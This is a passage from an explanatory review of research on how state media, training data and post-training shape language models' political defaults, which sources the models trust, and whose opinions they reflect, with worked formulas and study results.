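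For Study 6, the team went beyond China and chose 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the world's speakers of its official language, so that one government's media could plausibly dominate the text in that language. They asked about 134 political questions per country in the local language and in English, and compared the results with Reporters Without Borders' ranking of countries, the World Press Freedom Index. The lower a country's press freedom, the more often the local-language answer was more favourable than the English one. In the freest countries, there was little difference, or the local-language answer was less favourable.

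Countries with an unfree press differ from others in many ways, and English-language writers may be harsher about them. The team partly addressed this by repeating the comparison with Spanish or Chinese in place of English, and the pattern held. It disappeared when they asked about the United States and China in the same local languages, so the local language did not make the model's answers more favourable to governments in general. They could not rule out that people in less free countries write more favourably about their rulers for reasons of their own.

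Waight and colleagues expect an institution to have the most influence when it produces a lot of text, words its main ideas consistently, and writes in a language that is scarce in the corpus and mostly confined to one country. Turkmen is a good example of such a language. Many countries share Arabic, so by this reasoning the Sudanese foreign ministry would have trouble swaying Arabic answers on its own. The mechanism does not depend on censorship. A small additional study of official vaccine schedules from more than 59 countries suggested that public health bodies can shape answers in the same way.

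### The replication on newer models

The paper spent nearly a year and a half in review, and by the time it appeared the companies had retired most of the models in it. The team therefore repeated studies 2, 4 and 6 on models that were current in 2026 and put the results on a companion website.

*Model Audit*, the page that repeats study 4, covers nine models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. All nine were still more favourable to Chinese leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. This time a panel of six language models judged the answers, which reduces the problem of a model judging its own. *Model Audit* also left out every question that a model had refused in either language. In the original method, a refusal usually lost to a real answer, so a model that refused mainly in one language would have seemed biased. But leaving out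 refusals probably removed the most sensitive questions for Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro, which each refused more than a fifth of the questions.

*Cross-National Audit* repeats the comparison of 37 countries, again excluding refusals, and finds the same relationship with press freedom. Refusal rates ranged from 2.5% for GPT-5.5 to 33.6% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, so the result is more complete for some models than others.

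Results from the memorisation test are harder to compare across model generations. *Memorization Evidence* reports higher rates for newer and larger models, but the team told the new models to continue the text without comment, allowed them 256 tokens where the old ones had 64, and accepted a match anywhere in the output. They applied the looser matching to the old completions as well, but a match still has more places to occur in a longer output. Comparing state phrases with ordinary web phrases within one model is safer, and the state phrases still had higher memorisation rates in that comparison.

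The training experiment was replicated on Llama 3.1, a model from 2024, but not on any model from 2026, so the claim in Good Authority's article that the team reran "all of our analyses" is too broad. The causal evidence therefore comes from old and fairly small models, while the evidence from current assistants is observational.

The team accept that none of the six studies is decisive alone, but argue that state control of the media is the best explanation for all six together. That seems right if "control" includes censorship. Removing critical writing from the Chinese web would make the remaining text more favourable even if nobody copied scripted articles, and in study 3 the random sample of Chinese web text also shifted the model. The evidence that the scripted articles are responsible is weaker. These effects could also arise without any intent to influence language models, and the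 team have found no sign that governments deliberately tried to do so in the past, though they expect governments to try.

### Left- and right-leaning text

In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025, revised September 2026), Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues measured political slant in the training data of three open models: OLMo 3 7B, Falcon2 11B and Pythia 12B. They chose these models partly because their corpora do not overlap. Two language models, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.5 27B, labelled about 1.4 million English documents as left-leaning, right-leaning or neither.

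| Dataset | Used for | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Left documents per right document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | Pretraining, OLMo 3 | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 | Last part of pretraining, OLMo 3 | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb | Pretraining, Falcon2 | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile | Pretraining, Pythia | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| SFT mix | Post-training on example answers, OLMo 3 | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
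| DPO mix | Post-training on preferences, OLMo 3 | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

Left-leaning documents outnumber right-leaning ones in every row. The true imbalance may be larger, because on news articles that people had already labelled, the classifier found 75% of the right-leaning ones but only 59% of the left-leaning ones. A separate count, based on the known leanings of news outlets instead of the classifier, also found more left-leaning than right-leaning material in the three pretraining sets where the team could make it. The great majority of documents in every dataset are neither left nor right. The imbalance is a bias only in the statistical sense, and Ceron and colleagues do not argue that the split should be even.

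They then compared the data with the models on eight policy issues, such as environmental protection, migration and the welfare state. For the data, they took the number of documents that support a policy, S, and the number that oppose it, O, and calculated

stance = (S − O) / (S + O)

With 300 documents in favour of a policy and 100 against, the stance is 0.5. To measure the models' stances, the study used 239 statements from European voting advice websites, for example that childcare should be free for at least three days a week. Each model was given each statement in six wordings, with 12 different instructions and 30 repetitions, which produced 2,160 answers per statement. Scores could range from −1, for a model that always opposed a policy, to 1, for one that always supported it.

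The team paired each model with the data from its own training and calculated the correlation across the eight issues. The average over seven pairs was r = 0.88, where 1 is a perfect positive correlation. The values ranged from 0.66 for Pythia to 0.96 for OLMo 3 after its first stage of post-training. Pythia gave many unusable answers, and its result is not statistically significant.

The correlation of 0.88 is weaker evidence than it sounds because each value behind it rests on only eight points. Falcon2's correlation is also 0.88, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.46 to 0.98, or from moderate to almost perfect. The eight issues are also not independent. People who want a larger welfare state also tend to want more environmental protection, and the models mostly favoured four of the policies and opposed three. If this split between favoured and opposed policies accounted for 88%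 of the variation in both the data and the model, r would be 0.88 even if, within each group, the strength of the data's stance were unrelated to the strength of the model's.

The four pretraining datasets also have nearly the same profile, with an average correlation of 0.96, so a model would match a corpus it wasn't trained on almost as well as its own. The seven pairs are therefore closer to a single observation that open models and open English corpora lean the same way on the same issues.

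A base model, which has been through pretraining only, can get a political stance only from its corpus, so in some sense the corpus must be responsible. But the correlation does not show which feature of the corpus matters. It might be the number of left-leaning documents, their style, their subjects or the kinds of site they come from. Ceron and colleagues state that their result does not establish that changing the data would change the model in proportion. Establishing that would require changing the mixture and training again, as Waight and colleagues did with Chinese news.

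### Pretraining or post-training?

Who could change a default depends on which training stage produced it. The developer has to collect different text and start again if the default comes from pretraining, but new example answers or different raters might be enough if it comes from post-training.

The mathematics of post-training gives a reason to expect traces of both. One common method trains a reward model, a second program that learns from human ratings to score answers, and then adjusts the assistant to score well without straying too far from where it began. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, give the standard result for what this process approximates. For two answers A and B to the same question, with rewards r(A) and r(B),

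P_after(A) / P_after(B) = P_before(A) / P_before(B) × e^(β(r(A) − r(B)))

where β sets how much the reward counts against staying close to the starting model. Suppose that the starting model is 20 times as likely to explain Sudan's hunger with "conflict and climate" as with "armed groups are blocking food". If the raters like both answers equally, the exponential equals 1 and the assistant remains 20 times as likely to give the first. To make the two equally likely, the second answer needs a reward advantage of ln 20 / β, or about 3 when β is 1. On this account a default from pretraining survives wherever the raters have no view, and how one orders the causes of a famine is just the kind of thing on which a rater might have none.

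Christian and colleagues found that the reward models, which are meant to bring in human preferences, also carry over preferences from pretraining, because developers build them from language models. They examined ten leading open reward models, some built on Google's Gemma 2 and others on Meta's Llama 3. When a prompt asked for "the greatest thing ever" in one word, a Gemma-based model scored variations of "Love" highest and a Llama-based one variations of "Freedom", although the same developer had trained both on the same ratings. Across many such prompts, the Llama group favoured words about individual achievement and the Gemma group words about relationships. The difference was medium-sized, and the team also found it in the base versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, before any training on ratings.

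In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) tested whether a model's cognitive biases come from pretraining or fine-tuning. They fine-tuned two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on their own instruction sets and on each other's, repeating each run three times to measure chance variation. They then tested the models for 32 biases, such as the framing effect, in which a treatment described as having a 90% survival rate appeals more than one described as having a 10% death rate. Models with the same pretraining had more similar biases than models fine-tuned on the same instructions, which suggests that the biases come mainly from pretraining. The same pattern appeared in versions of Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B that other developers had fine-tuned.

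This is strong evidence about the models and biases tested, but it applies only partly to default judgements. None of the tests concerned which source to believe or which explanation of a famine to prefer. The swap covered training on example answers but not training on ratings. OLMo and T5 also differ in size, design and training text, so "pretraining" here covers every difference between the base models. Fine-tuning also affected how strongly a bias showed. On one test of whether a believable conclusion makes an argument seem valid, T5's score went from −0.03 to 0.50 after its original instruction training, while OLMo's went from 0.04 to −0.32. Itzhak and colleagues suggest that pretraining creates a tendency and fine-tuning brings it out or modifies it.

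Base models provide further evidence for an early origin. In the study by Ceron and colleagues, the base version of OLMo 3 already correlated with its pretraining data at 0.91 to 0.92. Post-training raised the correlation only to between 0.93 and 0.96 and did not change the direction of the model's stances. This evidence comes from a single model because OLMo 3 was the only one in the study with open data for every stage.

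Li, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Attributing Culture-Conditioned Generations to Pretraining Corpora*, traced individual words in a model's output back to its training text. They had the base model OLMo-7B complete sentences such as "My neighbor is Japanese. At dinner, my neighbor probably likes to eat", 300 times for each of 110 cultures, and did the same for clothing. For every food or garment the model produced, they searched the corpus for documents that mentioned the item near the culture's name and weren't mainly about other cultures. If one culture had an exceptionally high share of an item's documents, they counted the link between that culture and the item as memorised.

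That accounted for 46% of the foods and 26% of the clothes. Cultures that appear often in the corpus had more memorised items, and some that appear rarely had none. For those, the model used items that are common throughout the text, such as chicken or a T-shirt, or items from a better-covered culture, as when it described a Korean neighbour wearing a kimono. No post-training was involved, so the pattern must come from pretraining. When a culture is underrepresented, the model can give a fluent answer that is generic or describes another culture, without any sign that it lacks the information.

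Part of the case that post-training shapes a model's opinions is that political documents in its data, though rarer than in pretraining (about 2.5% against 5.4%), are much more imbalanced, as the table above shows. The example answers for OLMo 3 also take significantly stronger stances than the pretraining text on five of the eight issues. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) reports controlled experiments in which post-training amplified the imbalance of opinions in its data, so a modest majority in the data could become a stronger preference in the model. Whether later attempts to remove a preference succeeded depended on the training method and the mix of opinions. Preferences also passed from a "teacher" model to a "student" that learned from its output, so a developer can import another company's defaults without choosing them.

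Post-training also makes a model's answers less varied. *From Fallback to Frontline* (2026), a study of models as stand-ins for human annotators, compared base and post-trained versions of the same models. The base versions gave more varied answers but were less biased on average. For Gemma 3 12B, post-training cut the variance by a factor of 33. The study calls this soft evidence, because nobody varied the post-training recipe while holding the rest fixed. If a base model gives the colonial explanation of poverty one time in ten, its post-trained version might never give it, even if the balance of views learned in pretraining has hardly changed.

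Pretraining and post-training both push models towards American English. *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?* (Nayeem and Rafiei, 2026) compared 1,813 pairs of American and British forms. American spellings made up 73% to 87% of occurrences in six pretraining corpora, and American forms were the majority in all 21 post-training datasets. When ten models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, answered ordinary questions in English, 66% to 79% of their answers read as American.

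The British-made StableLM 2 showed the same pattern. Its tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens, divides the tested words exactly as GPT-4's does, which is another way one developer's choices can end up in another's product. In all five model families with versions available from before and after post-training, the extra penalty for British forms was larger after it. That fits the idea that pretraining creates a preference and post-training strengthens it, but Nayeem and Rafiei note that only a controlled change to the training could prove this.

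These results suggest that many tendencies originate in pretraining, and that post-training has a large effect on how strongly and consistently they appear. The evidence is weaker for trust in sources. Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained a model to favour a tag by having it predict text. Pretraining and the first stage of post-training both use this task, so either could produce the same effect. None of the studies here swapped training stages and then measured whom the model believed.

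Developers can also change a model far more than the ordinary mix of web text would. When Waight and colleagues compared answers from the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 with GPT-4o's, DeepSeek's were more favourable to China for 99% of the questions. Its successor, V4 Pro, shows only a small gap between languages, with the Chinese answer more favourable to China than the English one 59% of the time. *Model Audit* attributes the small gap to English answers that are already strongly favourable and describe China's political system as "whole-process people's democracy". *Cross-Model Audit*, which was designed to detect such cases by comparing models within the same language, ranks V4 Pro as the most favourable to China in both languages. State outlets of all countries supply only a fraction of one per cent of English web pages, so ordinary English text probably doesn't explain this result. DeepSeek's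 choices in selecting documents or in post-training are a more likely explanation.

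## Controlled tests of which sources a model believes

Controlled tests can show whether a finished assistant favours claims from ministries over claims from newspapers, because they change only the name attached to a claim. If the answer changes, the model has a source preference, which is a tendency to favour information because of who is said to have published it. Training experiments with random tags can show only that a model is able to learn to favour some sources over others.

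A controlled test has to attach different source names to the same text. Otherwise, a model that picks a Reuters report over a blog post might be responding to the name, the prose or the number of facts.

### Invented agencies, newspapers and people

Schuster and colleagues invented the facts as well as the sources. They started with 373 fictional entities, such as people, buildings and events, and gave each one attributes such as a date of birth or a headquarters. They then changed one attribute at a time to make 7,440 pairs of tables that disagree on a single fact. For example, two tables might give different nationalities for a woman called Sarah Kim, with nothing to make either more plausible.

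The team then assigned each table a source, which was a newspaper, a government agency, a private individual or a social media account. The newspapers had common American titles, such as Herald, with fictional place names. The government agencies were bodies such as a civil registry, and the social media accounts had names like @GrantedMortal7505. The team tested 13 open models from 2024 and early 2025, in the Qwen2.5, OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families, with between 3 and 72 billion parameters.

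A model saw both tables and a question, and had to answer A or B. The team recorded the probability of each letter, written p below, and rescaled the two so that they add up to 1:

P(A) = p(A) / (p(A) + p(B))

They did this once without sources and once with them, and took the difference:

source preference = P(A, sources named) − P(A, no sources)

Suppose the model gives A a probability of 0.44 and B 0.36 when no sources are shown, with the rest on other tokens. Then P(A) is 0.44 / 0.80 = 0.55. The model leans towards A for a reason unrelated to sources, such as the order of the tables. When the prompt attributes table A to a civil registry and table B to a social media user, the probabilities become 0.63 and 0.27, so P(A) is 0.63 / 0.90 = 0.70. The source preference is 0.70 − 0.55 = 0.15, or 15 percentage points in favour of the registry. A negative number would mean the model favoured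 the user. The team averaged this preference over all the pairs, with each pair in both orders.

All 13 models favoured a table with any named source over one marked "No source available". The combined ranking of named sources put government first, then newspapers, then private individuals and social media users, and 11 of the 13 models preferred both kinds of institution to both kinds of individual. Every model also leaned towards newspapers with a larger circulation and accounts with more followers. Personal characteristics made little difference. Most models slightly favoured older people, people with academic titles and women, whereas surveys tend to find that human readers give men more credit.

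A model can rank sources consistently while only slightly preferring one to another. For Gemma 3 4B, one of the smallest models, having a source mattered much more than which source it was. A government source had an advantage of 29.6 points over no source, but only 3.4 points over a social media user.

### When repetition outweighs the source

Schuster and colleagues then set the top of the ranking against the bottom. A government agency backed one answer and social media users backed the other, in one of three arrangements:

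- Two different users each had a table of their own, with identical content.
- The same two users shared one table, which named them both in its header.
- One user's table appeared twice.

When the two users had separate tables, every model switched to their answer, with an average shift of 34 points. When the users shared one table, the models kept the government's answer, and the shift was only 6 points. When one user's table appeared twice, the models switched again, by an average of 30 points, though the second copy contained no new evidence. The models responded mostly to how often the text appeared, and much less to how many sources supported it. People have a similar weakness, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. Further training removed most of the models' repetition effect in one small model.

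A short calculation shows how far this is from sensible use of the evidence. Suppose that a registry is right 95% of the time and a social media user 80% of the time, that they make their errors independently, and that only two answers are possible. The odds in favour of the registry against one user are

(0.95 × 0.20) / (0.05 × 0.80) = 4.75

which is a probability of 83%. Against two users who agree, they are

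(0.95 × 0.20²) / (0.05 × 0.80²) ≈ 1.19

or 54%. A second independent user should therefore count for a lot, whether the two share a table or not, and a duplicate should count for nothing. The models nearly ignored the second user in the shared table and treated the duplicate as a new witness.

A search about Sudan could easily put five copies of the same wire story or ministry statement in front of a model.

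### Choosing between real outlets, journals and sellers

Tests with invented sources measure trust in a type of source. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) tested how 12 models from six developers treat the names of real sources. Two were GPT-4.1 Mini and GPT-4.1 Nano, whose sizes OpenAI has not published. The other ten were open models with 1 to 15 billion parameters. All 12 date from 2024 or early 2025.

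The team tested each model in two ways. In the direct test, they gave it two names and asked which had the higher standards. In the indirect test, they gave it two items with equivalent content, each under a different name, and asked it to choose one. The model might play an editor choosing a report to publish, a lecturer choosing a paper for a seminar or a buyer choosing between two shops that sell the same product. Every source met every other source equally often, so the score is simple:

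preference percentage = comparisons won / comparisons entered

A model with no preferences would give every source 50%.

The larger models had stronger preferences, and wherever models had strong preferences, they largely agreed on the ranking. Khan and colleagues suggest they may agree because they learned from much of the same web text. Meta and DeepSeek had each post-trained an assistant from the same pretrained Llama model, and the two assistants had markedly different preferences. This is a single pair of models, but it is direct evidence that post-training can change which sources a model favours.

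Trust also depended on the subject. Models chose the paper labelled *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time when the subject was medicine and 19% of the time when it was computer vision. The electronics chain Best Buy won 97% of comparisons for electronics and 51% for groceries. Models sometimes got this wrong, as when they ranked *Symmetry*, a physics and mathematics journal, above a specialist translation workshop for papers on computational linguistics. Trust in news outlets depended much less on the subject, perhaps because most of them cover many subjects.

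In another experiment, the models chose between real offers on Amazon, where most sellers are little-known businesses. Without famous names to guide them, the models relied mostly on ratings and price, though they differed in how much weight they gave each. Their choices often differed from those of Amazon's own algorithm for picking the default seller, which heavily favours products that Amazon sells or ships.

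The test closest to everyday news reading used AllSides, a site that collects left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning coverage of the same event. Khan and colleagues took 3,855 events with one article of each kind, and asked the models which of the three articles they would publish on the basis of journalistic standards. In one condition, they hid the outlets' names. In another, they showed them. In three more, they swapped names between articles, so that a right-leaning outlet's article might appear under a left-leaning outlet's name. (A sixth condition told the models not to favour any outlet, which hardly helped.)

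The models passed over right-leaning articles more often when they were shown the outlets' names. When the names were swapped, most of the larger models readily chose right-leaning articles that carried the name of a left-leaning or centrist outlet, which showed that much of the tendency depended on the name. The smallest models, whose preferences were already weak, chose much the same articles regardless of the names.

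Studies that infer a model's politics from the news it recommends can therefore make it look as though the model dislikes conservative arguments when it mostly distrusts conservative outlets. The swap does not show that this distrust is mistaken, since a human editor who relies on Reuters would also choose differently if someone secretly changed the bylines.

Khan and colleagues also tested whether the rankings could be explained simply by how often each outlet appears near words of praise. They searched ten large pretraining corpora for documents containing both an outlet's name and the phrase "journalistic standards". The counts did not match the rankings. Fox News often appeared with the phrase but ranked low, while CNN and the BBC appeared with it less often but ranked high.

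The result rules out only a crude version of the idea, because a document that accuses Fox News of violating journalistic standards counts the same as one that praises it. A model that has learned to predict text would treat the two very differently, so what the documents say about an outlet may still explain its rank. One phrase is also a narrow sample of what people write about the press.

### How models rate news outlets when asked

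In other studies, researchers ask the model directly how credible an outlet is. The largest is *Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings* (Yang and Menczer, 2023). The final 2025 version extended it to nine models, all from 2024: GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o, GPT-4, o1-mini, two versions of Gemini 1.5 and three sizes of Llama 3.1. Yang and Menczer gave each model only a site's address and asked for a rating from 0 to 1, or −1 to mark the site as unknown. They did this for 7,523 news sites and compared the results with a list that combines six sets of expert ratings.

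Spearman's rank correlation is 1 when two raters put the sites in the same order and 0 when their orders are unrelated. On the 3,077 sites that every model rated, the models' average Spearman correlation with one another was 0.79. Their average correlation with the experts was 0.50, and no model's was above 0.55.

If the models' errors were unrelated, two models that each correlate with the experts at 0.50 would correlate with each other at only about 0.50 × 0.50 = 0.25. They actually correlate at 0.79, so the models share most of their differences from the experts. Yang and Menczer suspect that the models summarise descriptions of each outlet from training text they have in common. Whatever the cause, a second model's rating of a source adds little independent evidence to the first one's.

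Five of the nine models misidentified aldf.com, the site of the American Lyme Disease Foundation, as that of the Animal Legal Defense Fund. Within each model family, larger models declined to rate unfamiliar sites more often than smaller ones did.

Yang and Menczer also looked at 2,683 sites whose American audiences lean towards one party. They subtracted the expert rating from the model's rating, which accounts for the left-leaning sites in the sample having better expert ratings on average. Seven of the nine models still rated left-leaning sites more generously than right-leaning ones. Telling a model that it was a Democrat or a Republican usually shifted its ratings in favour of that party's outlets, and telling it that it was an independent brought its ratings closest to the experts' ratings.

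A similar lean appears when models choose what to cite. In *How LLMs Fail to Support Fact-Checking* (2025), researchers gave ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini a list of ten outlets to draw on. ChatGPT and Claude mostly cited the *Washington Post*, the *New York Times* and CNN, and seldom cited Fox News or the *New York Post*. The researchers did not hold content constant across outlets, so the better-known papers may have covered the claims more fully. Gemini's lean was less clear, because 99.4% of its citations were to sources outside the list.

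A model's answers about a source's credibility imperfectly predict how it uses information from that source. Schuster and colleagues asked their 13 models directly which of two sources was more credible, for 15 kinds of contrast. In 139 of the 195 cases, the model's stated preference matched the one it showed when given conflicting tables, but was stronger. In 38, the model had a significant preference for one source when asked and for the other when it had to use the information. Khan and colleagues also found that the match between their direct and indirect tests varied widely between models and types of source. Ratings like those that Yang and Menczer collected therefore probably exaggerate how strongly a model's trust affects its answers, and occasionally get the direction wrong.

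### The same text under another author's name

An author's stated identity can change how a model judges an argument as well as a fact. In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, Germani and Spitale (2025) used four models available in early 2025: o3-mini, DeepSeek Reasoner, Grok 2 and Mistral. Each model wrote 50 short statements on each of 24 contested topics, for a total of 4,800 texts. Each then rated its agreement with every text from 0 to 100% under ten conditions, for a total of 192,000 ratings. Each condition either gave no author or attributed the text to "a person", "a person from China", a person from France or the United States, or one of several language models.

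With no author named, average agreement was above 90% for every combination of writer and rater. Attributing the texts to a person from China lowered the ratings all four models gave, and DeepSeek's fell most, by 6.2 points overall. On international relations, which covered Taiwan, Ukraine and Gaza, DeepSeek's ratings fell by 24.4 points, Grok 2's by 14.2, Mistral's by 4.5 (not statistically significant) and o3-mini's by 2.6. The attribution had no visible effect on environmental topics. On Gaza, DeepSeek and Mistral agreed slightly more with the supposed Chinese author. On healthcare, attributing the texts to an American lowered ratings instead, especially Grok 2's.

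Individual ratings suggest that the models marked down statements that did not seem to fit the source's nationality. DeepSeek rated a statement in favour of Taiwan's sovereignty 85% when it came from "a person" and 0% when it came from "a person from China". The model's explanation was that a Chinese person would be expected to uphold the One-China principle. Grok 2 rated a defence of universal public healthcare 95% when it came from "a person" and 0% when it came from an American, because the proposal did not fit the American system.

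Germani and Spitale argue that the models marked down texts that did not fit the position of the author's government, rather than being biased against Chinese people in general. If that is right, the ratings measured something closer to how unexpected a view was than to distrust of its author. The effect could still be serious, because it falls hardest on people who disagree with their own government. DeepSeek's agreement with a defence of press freedom dropped from 95% to 20% when the text was attributed to a Chinese author, so a Chinese dissident would have been marked down far more than a Chinese official who expressed the expected view.

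UZH's announcement, *AI Evaluates Texts Without Bias*, claims more than the results support. It treats agreement between the models as a sign that they are unbiased until someone reveals the source. But the models were rating texts that they or similar models had written, and Yang and Menczer found that models can agree with one another and still differ from an outside standard. The announcement also reports a strong anti-Chinese bias in all the models, a description that fits DeepSeek and Grok 2 on geopolitics much better than o3-mini.

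An institution's name can have a similar effect. *Prestige over merit* (2025) had a language model review identical manuscripts under different authors' names. The model gave authors at low-prestige institutions lower quality scores in every field, and it penalized women at those institutions further. Prestige had a smaller and statistically fragile effect on recommendations to reject.

### Are the preferences warranted?

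A model can be right to prefer some sources, such as the IPC over Sudan's foreign ministry on the extent of hunger, or a civil registry over a user on a date of birth. By the calculation above, a registry that is right 95% of the time should have an advantage of 33 points over a user who is right 80% of the time. Gemma 3 4B gave the registry about a tenth of that, so its preference on this sort of fact looks, if anything, too weak.

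The expert ratings support part of this defence. A correlation of 0.50 is far better than chance, so the models can partly distinguish reliable outlets from unreliable ones. The experts also rated left-leaning sites higher on average, so some of the preference for left-leaning outlets in the AllSides test may be warranted.

Seven of the nine models favoured left-leaning sites more than the experts' ratings would justify. The experts are not a perfect standard, so the models could be right where the two disagree. Yang and Menczer warn that any bias in the human ratings would carry over into their results, which also concern mainly the United States. The comparison could also make the models look better than they are, because some rating organisations publish their ratings online, and these may have been in the training data. The models could then match the experts by recalling their ratings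 rather than by judging the sites.

The way models handle credentials is a better test, because it needs no outside standard. A model with good reasons for its trust should at least treat the same fact the same way each time. Khan and colleagues replaced the sources' names with facts about them. For research journals, the models consistently favoured a higher h5-index, which is the largest number h such that h of a journal's papers from the last five full years have at least h citations each.

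For news outlets, the models' direct answers did not match their choices between articles. When asked directly, GPT-4.1 Mini favoured outlets with fewer followers on X, but when choosing between articles it favoured outlets with more. Models also treated an outlet's age and its founding year differently, although both give the same information. GPT-4.1 Nano preferred the Associated Press's fact-checking service in 80% of comparisons when given its name, but in only 53% when given its X handle, @apfactcheck. Khan and colleagues point out that an impostor could exploit this by choosing a handle that looks like a trusted name.

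*Prestige over merit* found that when the model worked with invented CVs, it linked prestige to tenure, productivity and impact more strongly than they are linked in the real data, and sometimes in the wrong direction. Even if prestige is linked to quality, the model may give that link too much weight.

The broad ranking therefore seems sensible for the facts that Schuster and colleagues tested, but the strength of the preferences and many details look more like habits of association than considered trust. It is also unclear how far the ranking should extend. The invented agencies were bodies like a civil registry, and the disputed facts were the kind such bodies record. Sudan's foreign ministry is also a government source, so a model that applied the same ranking to the ministry's denial of famine would believe the ministry over a displaced people's committee that had seen the hunger first-hand.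 Schuster and colleagues think trust in institutions is generally good, but they add that interest groups can capture institutions and that marginalised people are sometimes more credible than the institutional account. They did not test a case in which the individual, rather than the institution, was in a position to know.

### What forced choices by small models leave open

An assistant asked about Sudan can report both accounts and say who gave each, or search for more evidence, instead of choosing A or B. Schuster and colleagues partly allowed for this by adding a third option, "Can't be answered", which was arguably the right response because both tables were equally plausible. Most models seldom used it. OLMo 2 7B gave it a probability of 0.2%, with or without named sources. Qwen2.5 32B, which was unusually cautious, gave it 59% without named sources and 46% with them. The ranking of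 sources stayed the same for 11 of the 13 models. However, the test was still multiple choice, and the models answered without step-by-step reasoning.

Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, tested more recent models in a more open task. They used Claude Opus, Sonnet and Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4, and two open models of about 32 billion parameters, Qwen and OLMo 3.1 Think. Each model read a workplace chat in which four sources disagreed about a number, such as the share of customers that a company keeps, and then gave its own estimate. The researchers varied how one of the four, an analyst, presented a figure. It might come as a bare claim, with a sound method and valid statistics, with the same method and impossible statistics, or with technical jargon from the wrong field. They measured the analyst's influence as

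influence = (model's estimate − average of the others) / (analyst's figure − average of the others)

which is 0 if the model sides with the others and 1 if it adopts the analyst's figure.

In one trial, the other sources put the share at about 82%, while the analyst put it at 49%, with a margin of error of 0.03 points either way. That precision would require a sample in the millions, but the analyst's sample had only 2,400 customers. Claude Sonnet 4.5's reasoning identified this problem and described the margin as suspicious, but its final estimate was 52% to 55%, which gives the analyst an influence of 0.82 to 0.91.

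Averages across trials showed a similar pattern. When the analyst disagreed with all the other sources, the analyst's average influence on Claude Opus 4.5 was 0.68 with valid statistics and 0.67 with impossible ones. For GPT-5.4, the figures were 0.58 and 0.48. Jargon from the wrong field had almost no effect, so the models were somewhat selective. When Pradhan and Goley showed them the analyst's claim alone and asked for a statistical review, each of the six models identified the impossible margin at least 95% of the time. The models could therefore check the claim, but mostly did not when they were weighing several sources at once.

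These results make it harder to dismiss the earlier findings as quirks of small models or of multiple-choice questions. However, Pradhan and Goley varied how the analyst presented the evidence, not who published it, so their experiment does not show whether newer models still rank governments above newspapers. The evidence on model size is mixed. Khan and colleagues found stronger preferences in larger models, which suggests that tests of small models understate the effect. Yang and Menczer found that larger models were more willing to admit not knowing an outlet, which ought to protect users from some bad judgements.

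That willingness matters most for outlets outside rich countries. In *Evaluating Credibility and Political Bias in LLMs for News Outlets in Bangladesh*, Prama and Islam asked nine models from OpenAI, Google and Meta about the country's 20 most popular outlets. The larger models often declined to rate them for lack of information, and the smaller ones were more likely to make things up. In *Profiling News Media for Factuality and Bias Using LLMs* (2025), models labelled popular outlets and American ones more accurately than obscure or foreign ones. But Yang and Menczer found no clear link between a site's popularity and how accurately models rated it, though models more often declined to rate less popular sites.

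The controlled tests cover a narrow range of news sources. Schuster and colleagues worked only in English and modelled their newspapers on American titles. The real outlets in the study by Khan and colleagues came from the United States, Europe and China. Neither study included an Arabic-language newspaper such as Al-Shorouk, which reported the Sudanese ministry's denial.

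## Survey comparisons of whose conclusions a model shares

Survey comparisons can show which conclusions a model reaches when no source is named, whereas putting different names on the same claim shows only which sources it believes. Pollsters record details such as people's country, income and religion, so researchers who put the same questions to a model can work out which group's answers are most like the model's.

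### How to measure the distance

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, used 1,498 multiple-choice questions from the Pew Research Center's polls of Americans. They recorded the probability a model gave to each answer, set refusals aside, and compared the result with the public's answers using the Wasserstein distance. This is the smallest average number of steps along the scale that answers must move to turn one set into the other. For N answers in order, it is

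W = |F₁ − G₁| + |F₂ − G₂| + … + |F_(N−1) − G_(N−1)|

where F_k is the share of the public that chose one of the first k answers and G_k is the same share for the model. The largest possible distance is N − 1, so

alignment = 1 − W / (N − 1)

and the team averaged this over all the questions.

Suppose a poll asks whether people trust the United Nations a great deal, a fair amount, not much or not at all. The public splits 20%, 40%, 30% and 10%. The model gives the first two answers 70% and 30%, and the others nothing. The running totals are 20%, 60% and 90% for the public and 70%, 100% and 100% for the model. They differ by 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, which add up to a W of 1.0, so the alignment is 1 − 1/3 = 0.67.

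A model that always gave the public's most common answer, "a fair amount", would score 0.77. One that picked at random would score 0.90, because random answers are spread out much like the public's. A model can therefore score low because its answers are too uniform, even if its opinions are common. Santurkar and colleagues found that ada, one of OpenAI's weakest models, had the highest alignment of all nine models with every ideological and income group, which is unlikely to reflect a better grasp of American opinion. The differences between a model's scores for different groups are more informative than its overall score.

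### The first results

The nine models, from OpenAI and AI21 Labs, are all long obsolete. Four were base models and five were post-trained. The base models' answers were closest to those of moderates, people on lower incomes, and Protestants or Catholics. The answers of OpenAI's post-trained models were closest to those of liberal, well-educated, high-income and mostly non-religious people. For example, the base model davinci had an alignment of 0.774 with liberals and 0.772 with the very conservative, while the post-trained text-davinci-003 had 0.721 and 0.661.

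text-davinci-003 was also further from the public as a whole, partly because it typically put more than 99% of its probability on one answer. It approved of Joe Biden more than 99% of the time, which no large group of Democrats would. On religion, though, the same model was closest to conservatives.

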